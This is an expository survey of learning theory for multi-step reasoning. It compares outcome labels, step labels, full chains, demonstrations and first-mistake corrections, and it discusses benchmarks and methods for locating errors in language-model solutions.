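A number of recordings that is polynomial in L can still be large. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out the power of L for step rewards between 0 and 1, so that totals can reach L. Their algorithm needs on the order of L⁴C/ε² recordings, where C is the step coverage coefficient of the best policy. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than L⁴/ε² on some problems where C is at most 2. The corresponding lower bound for learners that see every step reward is L³/ε², so by their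 account, having only totals adds one factor of L to the number of recordings needed.

Their hard problem resembles a lock with two candidates per dial, where the right candidate gives slightly more reward than the wrong one. Each recording consists of random choices, and its label is either 0 or L, with the probability set so that the label is correct on average but extremely noisy. A rough calculation suggests that on the same lock, step labels would need on the order of L²/ε² recordings, and a label that is the sum of L independently noisy step rewards would need L³/ε². Some of the extra recordings in this example are therefore needed because the label is noisy, not because it adds the steps together.

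Ren and Xie also extend their guarantee to labels that say only which of two solutions is better. The power of L stays the same, apart from constants that describe how reliably the comparison reflects the rewards. They treat these constants as fixed, but the constants grow exponentially with L if each step can contribute as much as 1 to the total reward and the comparison rule stays the same. For long chains, the guarantee for comparisons is therefore much weaker than the power of L suggests.

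### A learner that makes its own attempts

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, drop the recordings and let the learner explore. Coverage then can't refer to an existing data set, so they use coverability, which is the smallest coefficient that any single distribution of data could achieve against all the policies under consideration:

C_cov = min over μ of max over π of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a),

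with the second maximum also running over positions, states and steps. It is a property of the problem. If the lock's states include the digits so far, different policies can end in any of k^L chains, and the fairest distribution spreads itself evenly over them, so C_cov is k^L. If the state is only the number of the dial, it is k.

For summed rewards, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of C_cov · L³/ε² attempts, when totals are scaled to at most 1 and a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions is left out. This is about L times the guarantee for a comparable algorithm that sees step rewards. In each round, the learner makes L attempts. It follows its current plan for one step in the first attempt, two steps in the second, and so on, before switching to a fixed policy. The different switching points help separate the contributions of the steps.

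The algorithm also chooses its reward function and plan together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high reward. It can get stuck if it fits the rewards first. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-step problem and two candidate reward functions, where only the choice at the second step matters.

| Choice at the second step | Total if the first function is true | Total if the second function is true |
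|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.00 + 0.38 = 0.38 |
| Option 2 | 0.20 + 0.19 = 0.39 | 0.00 + 0.39 = 0.39 |

Suppose the first function is true, but the learner has tried only option 2, so both functions fit its data. If it settles on the second function, it will keep choosing option 2 and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. A learner that considers both functions when planning tries option 1, because one of them predicts 0.40 for it.

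### A sum that hides its parts

Without bounded coverability, even summed rewards can produce an exponential gap. Chen and colleagues' example has just two steps. The learner first picks a direction a from a long list of directions in d-dimensional space, one of which is the hidden target v. The alignment a·v is 1 if a is the target and at most 2/3 for everything else on the list. The rewards are:

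- first step: (1 + a·v + max(a·v − 2/3, 0)) / 3;
- second step: (1 − a·v) / 3, whatever the learner does there.

The second reward shows how close the guess was to the target, so a learner that sees it can get within ε of the best reward with on the order of d²/ε² attempts. But the two alignment terms cancel when the rewards are added, so the total is 2/3 for every direction except the target, which earns 1/9 more. A learner that sees only the total has to find the target by chance, and the list can contain on the order of 1.5^(d/2) directions, which is about 640 million when d = 100.

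This doesn't conflict with the guarantee for bounded coverability, since each direction leads to its own state and C_cov equals the length of the list. The problem doesn't arise with step rewards because they depend almost linearly on the direction, so the learner can generalise from one guess to all the others. First-mistake feedback has a similar effect on the lock, where one comment rules out every chain with the same failed opening. The direction example also shows that a large gap doesn't require a long chain.

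### When every step has to succeed

A proof with one false line out of twenty should not get 95% of the credit, so Ren and Xie also study a reward that multiplies the step scores together. Each step scores 0 or 1, and the solution scores 1 only if every step does. The hidden-chain problem uses this same reward.

For this reward, they prove that any learner with n recorded outcomes has an average loss of at least ¼(1 − n · 2^(1−L)) on some problem with L steps, even when the step coverage coefficient is at most 2. Getting the loss below 1/8 on every such problem therefore takes more than 2^(L−2) recorded outcomes, which is more than 262,144 for a chain of twenty steps.

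Whole-solution labels can be uninformative even when the recordings cover every step well. If a lock has two candidates per dial and the recordings choose at random, each right candidate appears in about half of them, so step coverage is close to ideal. But nearly every recording is labeled 0. A right step in a failed chain gets the same label as a wrong one, and the averages that revealed the combination of the lock that rewarded each correct dial would all be close to zero. If every dial were labeled, a single recording would reveal the combination.

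We could turn the product back into a sum by adding a flag to the state that records whether any mistake has occurred, and giving a reward of 1 at the last step if none has. Jia and colleagues' theorem then applies, but only one in 2^L random recordings reaches the end without a mistake, so the step coverage coefficient becomes 2^L and the exponential moves from the reward to the coverage.

To find out which other rewards are manageable, Ren and Xie define a coefficient κ that measures how much information about the steps survives in the outcome. It compares two candidate reward functions, with step rewards r and r′ and outcomes R and R′, on the recorded data:

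κ = max of [Σ E(r − r′)²] / E(R − R′)²,

where the sum runs over the steps and the maximum over all pairs of functions. A large κ means that functions which disagree about many steps still predict nearly the same outcomes. For the five-dial lock with random recordings, κ is 1 if the outcome counts the right dials and 50,000 if it reports only whether the lock opens. Ren and Xie prove a polynomial guarantee for a class of rewards in which κ and a similar coefficient for planning are moderate. They don't claim to have found all the learnable ones.

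If step labels are available, a system can be trained to maximize the number of right steps, but Emadi (2026) warns in *The Critical Horizon* that this can reward the wrong thing. A system that gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99 averages 99 right steps, but only 37% of its solutions are right throughout. Counting right steps can still be a good objective in this case, because raising the accuracy of every step improves both figures. The two goals can conflict when errors cluster. A policy that makes one mistake in every solution averages 99 right steps but never succeeds, while a policy that gets every step wrong in 1% of solutions and makes no mistakes in the rest has the same average and succeeds 99% of the time.

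Training directly on complete success is difficult when the success rate barely responds to small improvements in step accuracy. With 100 steps at 95% accuracy each, a small improvement changes the success rate only 0.6% as much as it changes the expected number of correct steps. Emadi suggests training first on the number of correct steps and shifting weight to complete success as accuracy rises.

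### Labels on some of the steps

Between a label on every step and a single label at the end, a grader could check every fifth or tenth step. Emadi analyses this through the rate at which the effects of a step fade. Suppose we want to know from outcomes whether step t was good. Let Δ² be the statistical difference (the chi-squared divergence) between the states that a good and a bad step lead to, and let η be the largest fraction of any such difference that can survive one further step. If η is below 1, telling the two cases apart takes at least on the order of

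1 / (η^(L−t) · Δ²)

outcomes. With n outcomes, the learner can judge only steps within about ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) of the end. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. For a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 109 steps if η = 0.9 and 32 if η = 0.7. Doubling the data at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

The lock fits this description if we record only whether the chain is correct so far. A wrong chain stays wrong, and a correct one stays correct at each step with probability p, the model's chance of writing a correct step, so η equals p. Emadi's conclusion that early steps are the hardest to judge assumes the same Δ² at every step. On the lock, random attempts rarely reach the late steps without an error, so Δ² is tiny there and all steps are equally hard to judge.

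An intermediate label shortens the distance the signal has to travel. Emadi finds that even spacing is best when η is the same throughout, because the worst-placed step is the one at the start of the longest unlabelled stretch. The cost of learning is exponential in the length of that stretch, so keeping the cost polynomial in L requires on the order of L/log L labels, which is not much sparser than labelling every step.

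We can check this on a lock with L = 20 dials and k = 2 candidates per dial, if a label after every g dials shows whether all the dials so far are right. The learner can then search one block of g dials at a time and needs at most (L/g)(k^g − 1) + 1 attempts.

| Steps between labels | Labels per attempt | Attempts at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 31 |
| 4 | 5 | 76 |
| 5 | 4 | 125 |
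| 10 | 2 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

Small gaps between labelled steps do little damage when each dial has few candidates. Labelling every second step then takes at most 310 labels in total, compared with 420 for labelling every step, so it would cost less if the grader charged by the label. With ten candidates per dial, however, a gap of two steps raises the worst case from 181 attempts to 991.

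### How the results fit together

An exponential gap can appear when coverage is poor or when the reward isn't a sum of step rewards, but neither condition always produces one. For example, Ren and Xie's polynomial guarantee also covers some rewards that aren't sums.

| Assumption | Kind of reward | Gap between outcome labels and step labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings with a bounded step coverage coefficient | Sum of step rewards | Polynomial in L | Jia and colleagues |
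| The same, with the power of L worked out | Sum of step rewards | One factor of L | Ren and Xie |
| New attempts, bounded coverability | Sum of step rewards | About one factor of L | Chen and colleagues |
| New attempts, unbounded coverability, nearly linear step rewards in d dimensions | Sum of step rewards | Exponential in d, even for two steps | Chen and colleagues |
| Recordings with a bounded step coverage coefficient | 1 only if every step succeeds | Exponential in L | Ren and Xie |
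| New attempts on the hidden chain, no useful recordings | 1 only if every step succeeds | k^L attempts against L(k − 1) + 1 with first-mistake feedback | Xu and colleagues, with the exact counts for the lock |
| Labels g steps apart, at most a fraction η of the signal surviving each step | Success that depends on the final state | At least order (1/η)^g outcomes for the worst-placed step | Emadi |

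## From one solved problem to a method that works on new ones

One demonstration is enough for the lock because the learner faces the same lock again and only has to copy the chain. A student who copies out the solution of 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 may still be unable to solve 4(x − 1) = 3x + 2. To solve a new equation, the student needs a rule that produces the next line from the lines so far, and a single demonstration usually fits several rules.

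In the demonstration, 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 becomes 3x = 2x + 11. One rule that fits this step is to remove the number subtracted on the left and add it on the right. Another is to remove that number and always add 6 on the right. The new equation expands to 4x − 4 = 3x + 2. The first rule gives the correct answer, x = 6, while the second gives x = 8.

Once problems vary, the useful count is therefore the number of solved examples it takes to rule out the bad rules. Suppose the problems come at random from a fixed source, one of N candidate rules is right, and the learner adopts any rule that fits all its examples. A rule that answers more than a fraction ε of problems wrongly survives m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. Joshi and colleagues give a bound of

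(2/ε) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))

examples for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidate rules, 5% error and 95% confidence, that is about 670 examples. The length of the chain doesn't appear, and the examples need only contain final answers. (These are the right answers themselves, which usually tell the learner more than the verdict "wrong" does.)

We can count mistakes on a stream of different problems, as we did on the lock. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies a learner that answers each problem and then sees either the right answer or the whole chain. If the questions are yes-or-no and the learner follows the majority of the rules that still fit what it has seen, each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules. With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, compared with one failure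 on the lock.

### Full chains and final answers as L grows

A language model's parameters allow far too many rules to list, so theorists often replace ln N with a dimension. If there are only two tokens, the VC dimension d is the largest number of partial texts after which the available rules can produce every combination of next tokens. The Littlestone dimension D is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts next tokens one at a time, and it is never smaller than d. Joshi and colleagues treat each token as a step, so L counts tokens here. Their bounds grow as follows, if we leave out ε and δ:

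| What limits the rules | Examples with final answers | Examples with full chains |
|---|---|---|
| A list of N rules | log N | log N |
| VC dimension d | dL | d log L |
| Littlestone dimension D | D log L | D log L |

The middle row shows how the two kinds of example differ. A set of m full chains contains mL partial texts, each followed by the right next token. Rules of dimension d can behave in at most roughly (mL)^d ways on those texts, and the logarithm of that bound grows only with log L. A learner that sees only final answers doesn't know which intermediate texts led to them. With two tokens, each problem can have about 2^L possible intermediate texts, so the logarithm of the corresponding bound grows with L.

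A simple family of rules shows how much more a learner can get from full chains than from final answers. Each rule stores a string of L zeros and ones. Given a number j, it writes out the whole string and then copies the jth digit as its answer. A learner sees the whole string in one full chain but only one digit in each final answer. If the numbers are random and the learner guesses the digits it hasn't seen, it needs about 230 final answers to reach an average error of 5% when L is 100, and about 2,300 when L is 1,000. Yet the VC dimension of these rules is 1, provided that each rule writes 0 after any text that departs from its own string. Joshi and colleagues prove that such growth is sometimes unavoidable. For every d and L, there is a family of rules for which any learner given fewer than dL/2 final answers can have, with probability at least 0.8, an error of 25% or more.

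The advantage of full chains depends on the same rule producing every step, as in a language model that uses the same weights throughout. Every line of a worked solution is then another example of that rule. If each of the L steps had its own rule, the learner would have to learn L rules, and Joshi and colleagues point out that the number of full chains needed would grow in proportion to L.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) later removed the log L. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, they prove that the number of full chains needed doesn't depend on L when d is finite, though their bound contains an extra factor that can be exponential in d. For final answers, they show that almost any growth rate between constant and linear in L, including √L, occurs for some family of rules, so a long chain doesn't necessarily make final answers inadequate.

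A single rule that fits all the examples can go wrong at any of L steps, and for some families of rules this raises the number of examples needed by a factor of log L. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* removes this factor by majority vote. The learner draws random samples from its examples, with replacement, finds a rule that fits each sample, and writes each token by a majority vote of these rules. Rules fitted to different samples can go wrong at different steps, so most of them can be right at each step. The number of rules needed grows with log L, and 16 are enough for a thousand tokens at 95% confidence.

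### How many answers one chain is worth

For a finite list of rules, the table gives full chains no advantage over final answers. *CoT Information* obtains a sharper bound by measuring how fast the chains expose a rule whose answers are wrong. The information that separates two rules h and h′ is

I(h, h′) = −ln P(h and h′ write the same chain and the same answer),

where the probability is over random problems. The CoT information I(ε) is the smallest value of I between the true rule and any candidate that gets more than a fraction ε of the answers wrong. A learner that adopts any rule consistent with the chains then needs at most

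(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples. The proof takes two lines. A rule with information I survives m examples with probability e^(−mI), and adding this up over at most N bad rules gives a total risk below δ. With final answers alone, the divisor is about ε, so one chain is worth about I(ε)/ε answers. The ratio is never below 1, which means that chains can't hurt as long as one of the candidate rules really wrote them.

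Suppose each problem is a worksheet of 20 unrelated subtractions, and only the last result counts as the answer. The wrong rule that is hardest to detect fails on 1% of subtractions. It gets a whole worksheet right with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, so I is 0.20. With a million candidate rules and 95% confidence, the learner needs 84 worksheets with every result shown, or about 1,670 with only the last. One worksheet with every result shown is as informative as 20 with only the last, as expected from 20 independent tests.

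Steps in reasoning aren't independent, so one chain can be worth more or fewer answers than it would be if they were. For example, a rule may produce errors in 30% of its chains but only 1% of its answers, because most of the errors cancel out. One chain is then worth about 35 answers. A chain that has nothing to do with how the answer comes about is worth no more than the answer alone, while a single example is enough to learn the rule if its chain spells the rule out.

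The simulations also produced very different ratios. The hundredfold to thousandfold savings mentioned earlier came from small automata, which are machines that move between a few states as they read a string. The sequence of states was the chain. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that one chain would teach as much as about 600 answers. Revealing only the first part of the sequence gave much of this benefit, and later states added less and less. In the other simulation, each new bit depended on a weighted sum of the eight before it. The predicted ratio was 6 and the measured ratio was about 5, so a gain in the hundreds is hardly typical of chains.

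Chains can do harm when no candidate rule can reproduce them. Suppose an expert's written solutions skip steps in a way the learner can't imitate, although it could learn to give the right answers. In the extreme case, every rule gets every chain wrong, so choosing the rule with the fewest wrong chains is arbitrary. Fitting only the answers would work.

### Many right answers and only one on show

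These theorems assume that each problem has one correct chain. When a problem has several, the learner needs to write only one of them. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the assumption that the learner can model how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. It assumes only that correctness is defined by one of N candidate reward functions, each of which accepts some answers to each problem and rejects the rest.

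Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a language model on demonstrations, picks the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. It can fail here even with only two candidate examiners. Suppose one accepts only exact fractions and the other also accepts rounded decimals. The demonstrator writes fractions, which both accept. The trained policy reproduces those fractions on the demonstrated problems, but on a new problem it may give any answer that either examiner accepts, including a decimal. More demonstrations don't help if most test problems are new, because the fractions never rule out the lenient examiner.

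We could restrict the learner to policies that choose evenly among all the answers a candidate accepts, but the learner may then select a wrong candidate because it accepts fewer answers. Suppose a problem has 11 right answers, and a false candidate accepts 10 answers, only one of which is right. If the demonstrator always shows that answer, its probability is 1/10 under the false candidate and 1/11 under the true one. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false candidate, however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting policy is right 10% of the time.

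A safer learner gives the answer that the largest number of surviving candidates accept. If all of them accept some answer, the learner can't go wrong. Otherwise, the next demonstration may eliminate a candidate. This limits the learner to N − 1 mistakes, but the number of mistakes can still grow in proportion to N. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and two possible answers in each round. Every candidate except the true one accepts the first answer. The true one accepts the second, and so do all the others except two, a different pair each time. The first answer wins by one vote but is wrong, and the demonstration of the second eliminates only that pair. This can go on for 499 mistakes.

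Joshi and colleagues reduce the limit to log₂ N by weighting the votes. After each demonstration, the learner does the following:

1. It removes every candidate that rejects the demonstration.
2. It doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.
3. It leaves the other weights unchanged.

The total weight can't rise, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it and so removes at least as much weight as it adds. The true candidate's weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't exceed the initial total of N. For a million candidates, the limit falls from 999,999 mistakes to 19. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the true one prevails after at most two mistakes. The learner achieves this without finding out whether its own answers were right. For random problems, the number of demonstrations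 needed is of order (log N + log(1/δ))/ε.

All this requires a demonstrator who is always right. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) covers the case where the demonstrator makes mistakes and the learner has to do about as well. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with 1/ε² in the worst case if the learner gives one answer, but only with 1/ε if it may give two or more and the best one counts.

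Their explanation uses a problem with two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the right one slightly more often, say 52% of the time. A learner allowed only one answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to detect that bias with 95% confidence, while a learner allowed two can give both. Allowing s answers, for s of at least 2, also reduces the log N in the bound to log N/log s. This reduction can disappear if the same answers have to do well under every candidate reward function at once. Both results assume that someone can pick out the best answer afterwards, which is easy for a program with tests and much harder for an unchecked proof.

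### Mistakes that no demonstration covers

A model trained only on correct chains has seen only correct partial solutions. When it works alone, its first mistake therefore leaves it with a partial solution unlike any in its training data, and it may then make more mistakes. Imitation learning researchers, who study learning by copying an expert, call this compounding error.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the learner errs with probability at most ε at each step of the demonstrator's own chains, which are L steps long, and that one mistake can ruin every step after it. The first mistake occurs at step t with probability at most ε and ruins at most L − t + 1 steps. Multiplying these two limits and summing over all steps gives an expected loss of at most εL(L + 1)/2 steps, which grows with L². With an error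 rate of 0.1%, a chain of 100 steps loses up to about five steps on average, and a chain of 1,000 steps loses up to about 500. If the learner recovered at once from each mistake, the average losses would be 0.1 steps and one step.

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The learner makes its own attempts, an expert names the right next step at each point the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on the old and new examples together. The loss then grows only in proportion to L, provided that an expert who took over after a mistake could recover with a small, fixed amount of added loss. In written reasoning, recovery can mean noticing that line 2 is wrong and going back to it. A correction, as defined for the lock, is like a DAgger label given only at the first mistake.

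Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra reconsidered the quadratic bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Behaviour cloning means training directly on demonstrations, without any correction of the learner's own attempts. In their paper on correct demonstrations, Joshi and colleagues prove a version of Foster and colleagues' guarantee for maximum likelihood that treats a complete solution as a single action. If the demonstrator is always right and follows one of N candidate policies, m demonstrations limit the learner's failure rate to

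6 · ln(2N/δ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million policies, 5% failures and 95% confidence, this is about 2,100 demonstrations, whether they have 20 lines or 2,000.

This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Complete demonstrations control the failure rate per solution, and a failed solution has only one first mistake. If 5% of solutions contain a mistake, the chance of a first mistake at each step averages 5% divided by L. For the same failure rate per solution, longer chains therefore have a lower error rate per step, and the quadratic bound limits the loss to about 5% of the steps.

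The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator's policy is on the learner's list and, in effect, that the same rule generates every step. With a separate rule for each step, ln N would grow with L. If a model can't quite match its demonstrator, some error will remain however much data it gets. It is still worth training such a model on its own attempts so that it learns to recover from mistakes.

### Which mistake to correct

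An expert reviewing an attempt can often choose which mistake to correct. In *Learning from partial correction*, Dasgupta and Luby (2017) study how much this choice matters. In each round, the learner gives a c-component answer to a random question. The expert accepts the answer if every component is right, and otherwise chooses one wrong component to correct. The learner then adopts any hypothesis that fits all the feedback so far.

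The main example is a learner that has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, labeling points above it 1 and the others 0. The true cut-off is 0, the learner starts at 1, and each correction moves its cut-off down to the corrected point. Each question contains ten random points. On average, an expert who corrects the lowest wrong point brings the cut-off down to 0.09 in the first round, while one who corrects the highest, which is the most glaring error, brings it down only to 0.91. A single random labeled point would bring it to 0.5 on average.

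Later, when few points are wrong, either expert's correction is worth nearly ten random labels, because the expert has found a rare mistake among ten points. Overall, the expert's choice can speed up or slow down learning by a factor of up to about c.

For a teacher who always corrects the earliest mistake, the components are the steps of a chain, and c equals L. The number of corrections this teacher needs depends on the rules under consideration. Suppose a student has to remove the brackets from −(a + b + … + j), which has ten terms, and knows that the minus sign changes the signs of the first n terms but doesn't know n. The student starts with n = 1 and changes no more signs than the corrections require. The teacher corrects the second term, then the third, and so on, making nine corrections in all, although correcting the last term first would have been enough. If the student instead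 believes that the minus sign changes the signs of the last n terms, the earliest mistake is in the first term, and correcting it is enough.

Dasgupta and Luby also prove a limit that holds however badly the expert chooses. With N hypotheses, the learner finds one that gets at most a fraction ε of the questions wrong within

2c · ((2/ε) · ln(N/δ) + 1)

rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. This covers the teacher who corrects the earliest mistake, as long as each problem has one right chain. For 20 steps, a million hypotheses, 5% error and 95% confidence, the limit is about 27,000 rounds, or 40 times the 670 examples from the first bound above. The number of rounds grows in proportion to L, much as the number of failures on the lock did with corrections instead of a demonstration.

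The learner in this theorem does not use the confirmed steps before the first mistake, although those steps and the correction already form an example of the next-step rule. A correction to line 7 of an attempt that went wrong in line 3 is less useful, because it gives the learner a correct line without the lines that lead to it.

Correcting the earliest mistake concentrates the teaching on early steps. If a student has a 90% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, the first mistake occurs at step 1 in one attempt out of 10, but at step 20 in only one out of 74. This hardly matters if the same rule produces every step. But if the last step needs a different skill, such as checking a solution against the original equation, the student will rarely receive a correction on it until the earlier steps have become reliable.

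## Finding the first mistake in a real solution

A teacher can correct the first mistake in a solution only if the solution contains one and she can find it. A wrong answer nearly always comes with a wrong step. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians read thousands of solutions written by language models, and fewer than 1% had a wrong final answer but no wrong step that the readers could find. The readers had more trouble agreeing on where the first mistake was, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because fewer than three of the five readers chose the same step.

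### Where the definition strains

Some of this disagreement comes from the idea of a first mistake itself. Most problems have several correct solutions, so a marker who compares an attempt with a single reference solution may flag a step that is right. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that language models struggled to locate the first error in a student's work even when they could see the reference solution.

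A step can be true but useless. If a student solving 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 writes "11 is a prime number" after the first line, the remark is correct but gets her no closer to x. Researchers treat such steps differently. VisualProcessBench, a benchmark for solutions to problems with images, labels them neutral, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) reports that its scoring ignores them. Zheng and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct when they trained a model on human labels.

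Retracted errors are harder to handle. Suppose the student writes "3x = 2x − 1", then "no, I should have added 6, so 3x = 2x + 11", and then "x = 11". The first false line is easy to find, but pointing it out doesn't help her because she has already fixed it. Wolf and colleagues place the first mistake at the earliest point where the chain is no longer part of any correct chain. If any text that ends in the right answer counted as a correct chain, no mistake would meet this definition, because the writer could always retract it. The definition therefore works only if correct chains must be right at every step. Someone must also decide where one attempt ends and the next begins.

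The location of the first mistake also depends on where the steps begin and end. A student who writes "3x − 6 = 2x + 5, so 3x = 2x − 1" on one line has made her first mistake in line 1, and a learner that rewrites the whole line discards a correct expansion of the brackets. Merging two steps that have ten candidates each also creates one step with a hundred candidates. Zheng and colleagues found that language models divide their solutions very unevenly, so they removed all the line breaks and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones.

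### Invalid steps and dead ends

A step is invalid if it doesn't follow from what precedes it. It is a dead end if no correct chain continues from it. These usually pick out the same line, but not in this attempt to make 24 from the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, using each exactly once:

1. 1 + 3 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 6
2. 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 6
3. 8 × 6 = 24

The first invalid step is line 3, since 8 × 6 is 48. The first dead end is line 1, because 4, 4 and 6 can't be combined to make 24. (A solution is 3 ÷ 4 = ¾, then 1 − ¾ = ¼, then 6 ÷ ¼ = 24.) A learner that keeps every line before the one marked as the mistake can succeed if line 1 is marked, but never if line 3 is.

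The counts for the lock therefore concern dead ends, which are harder to recognise. One multiplication shows that line 3 is wrong, but showing that line 1 is a dead end means trying every way of combining the three remaining numbers. This takes a minute or two with three numbers, but with thirty steps to go it could be as hard as the original problem.

The difference between an invalid step and a dead end matters less in a pure deduction, because a true line uses nothing up and the writer can ignore it and carry on. A valid step can be a dead end when it commits the writer to something, as line 1 does by using up the 1 and the 3. An invalid step can also avoid a dead end, at least if we judge by the final answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4.

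*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* makes a similar distinction in a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, where the solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Once a choice breaks a condition, ordinary software can display the conflict, and the model only has to learn to back up when it sees one. Other positions break no condition yet but can't lead to a solution. The researchers say these are strictly harder to recognise because the model has to look ahead, and their attempts to train a model to do this brought no benefit.

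### People, proof checkers and critics

Location labels usually come from human readers. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 chains that the language model PaLM 2 had written for five artificial tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise read each chain and stopped at the first wrong step. Their agreement scores were between 0.979 and 0.998, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

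The first mistake is harder to locate in competition mathematics. Zheng and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level training and still had to give them reference solutions, because readers who weren't sure how to solve a problem hesitated over their labels. Among the solutions with a mistake that weren't discarded, the first three readers agreed on its location in 67% of cases for GSM8K, a set of school problems, and in 48% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The remaining labels probably cover the easier cases.

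A formal proof checker such as Lean removes the disagreement because it accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. But it works only on proofs written in its own formal language, so someone first has to translate the solution, and a faulty translation can hide a mistake or introduce one. It also detects only invalid steps, so it would accept "1 + 3 = 4".

A critic model is a general language model prompted to find the first wrong step in a solution. A process reward model takes less compute to run. It scores every step, and the first score below a threshold marks the mistake. If the scores are 0.97, 0.94, 0.62 and 0.41, a threshold of 0.5 puts the mistake in step 4 and a threshold of 0.65 puts it in step 3. Training a process reward model requires step labels, which can come from people, from critics or from the method described next. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids step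 labels by transferring a language model's ability to judge solutions to a dedicated process reward model, so in effect the judgements still come from the language model.

### Finishing the solution from different points

We can look for the first mistake in a solution by having a model complete it many times from different points and checking only the final answers. The steps before a given point are presumably sound if some completions from there reach the right answer, and presumably contain a mistake if none do.

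If the opening lines of a solution can't lead to the right answer, no longer opening that includes them can either, so we can find the first mistake without testing every line. Suppose a 32-line solution has a wrong answer. We test the first 16 lines by generating completions from them. If any completion succeeds, the first mistake comes later, and we test the first 24 lines. If none does, we test the first eight. This binary search locates the mistake in five tests, while going line by line can take 31.

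Each test needs enough completions that a sound opening is unlikely to fail every time. If the model completes sound openings correctly one time in ten, 44 completions per test keep the total risk of rejecting a sound opening below 5%, and the whole search uses at most 220 completions. Checking line by line creates more chances for error, so the same reliability requires 61 completions per test and up to 1,891 in all.

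Early openings take more completions to test than this suggests, because the model has more lines left to get wrong. In the fifty-line solution where each line is right nine times in ten, a sound opening of 25 lines leads to a right answer 7% of the time, and testing it takes 41 completions to keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%. A sound opening of one line leads to a right answer 0.6% of the time and takes 522 completions to test at the same risk. Wolf and colleagues used 100 completions per opening in their AIME experiment, which wasn't designed to locate mistakes. With 100 completions, a sound opening with a 1% chance of success would get no right answers in 37% of tests.

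Completions from a weak model thus make good steps look bad. Completions can also hide mistakes. Every completion of "16/64 = 1/4" will probably succeed. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time from any opening, so we would have to look for a drop in the success rate, which takes more completions to measure. And a capable model may correct the mistake in the opening and get the right answer. Using a stronger model gives fewer false alarms but more missed mistakes. A missed mistake is worse for a learner that resumes from the named step, because the learner may then build on the error indefinitely.

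Right answers with wrong reasoning are common enough to matter. Among the solutions with a correct final answer in ProcessBench, these shares contained a wrong step:

| Source of the problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

On the hardest problems, a successful completion is only weak evidence that the earlier reasoning was sound. Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on which model writes the completions, so they may not suit solutions by other models.

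### Finding and correcting as separate skills

Tyen and colleagues were among the first to measure separately how well language models find mistakes and how well they correct them. To test finding, they gave five models the chains from their artificial tasks and asked them to identify the first mistake or say there was none. An answer counted only if it named the exact step. The best model, GPT-4, was right 53% of the time, and PaLM 2 about 25%. People had agreed almost unanimously on where the same mistakes were.

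GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how it was asked. It did best when it judged the steps one at a time, answering yes or no. Reasoning before each judgement raised its accuracy on the object-tracking task from 65% to 91% but lowered it on logical deduction from 68% to 10%. Judging every step also gives a model more chances to reject a correct one. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, it will accept a correct ten-step chain only 60% of the time.

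To test correction, the researchers supplied the true location of the first mistake. PaLM 2 rewrote that step, making up to eight attempts to produce a different one, and then finished the chain. For comparison, it also did this from a randomly chosen location.

| Task | Wrong answers that became right, true location | Wrong answers that became right, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 24% | 12% |
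| Tracking shuffled objects | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18% | 11% |
| Bracket matching | 18% | 5% |

Tyen and colleagues conclude that models can correct their reasoning once they know where it failed. Knowing the location roughly doubled the number of repairs on most tasks, but between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so the conclusion somewhat overstates what a single round achieved. In the lock example, too, one location is rarely enough, and the experiment didn't test further rounds.

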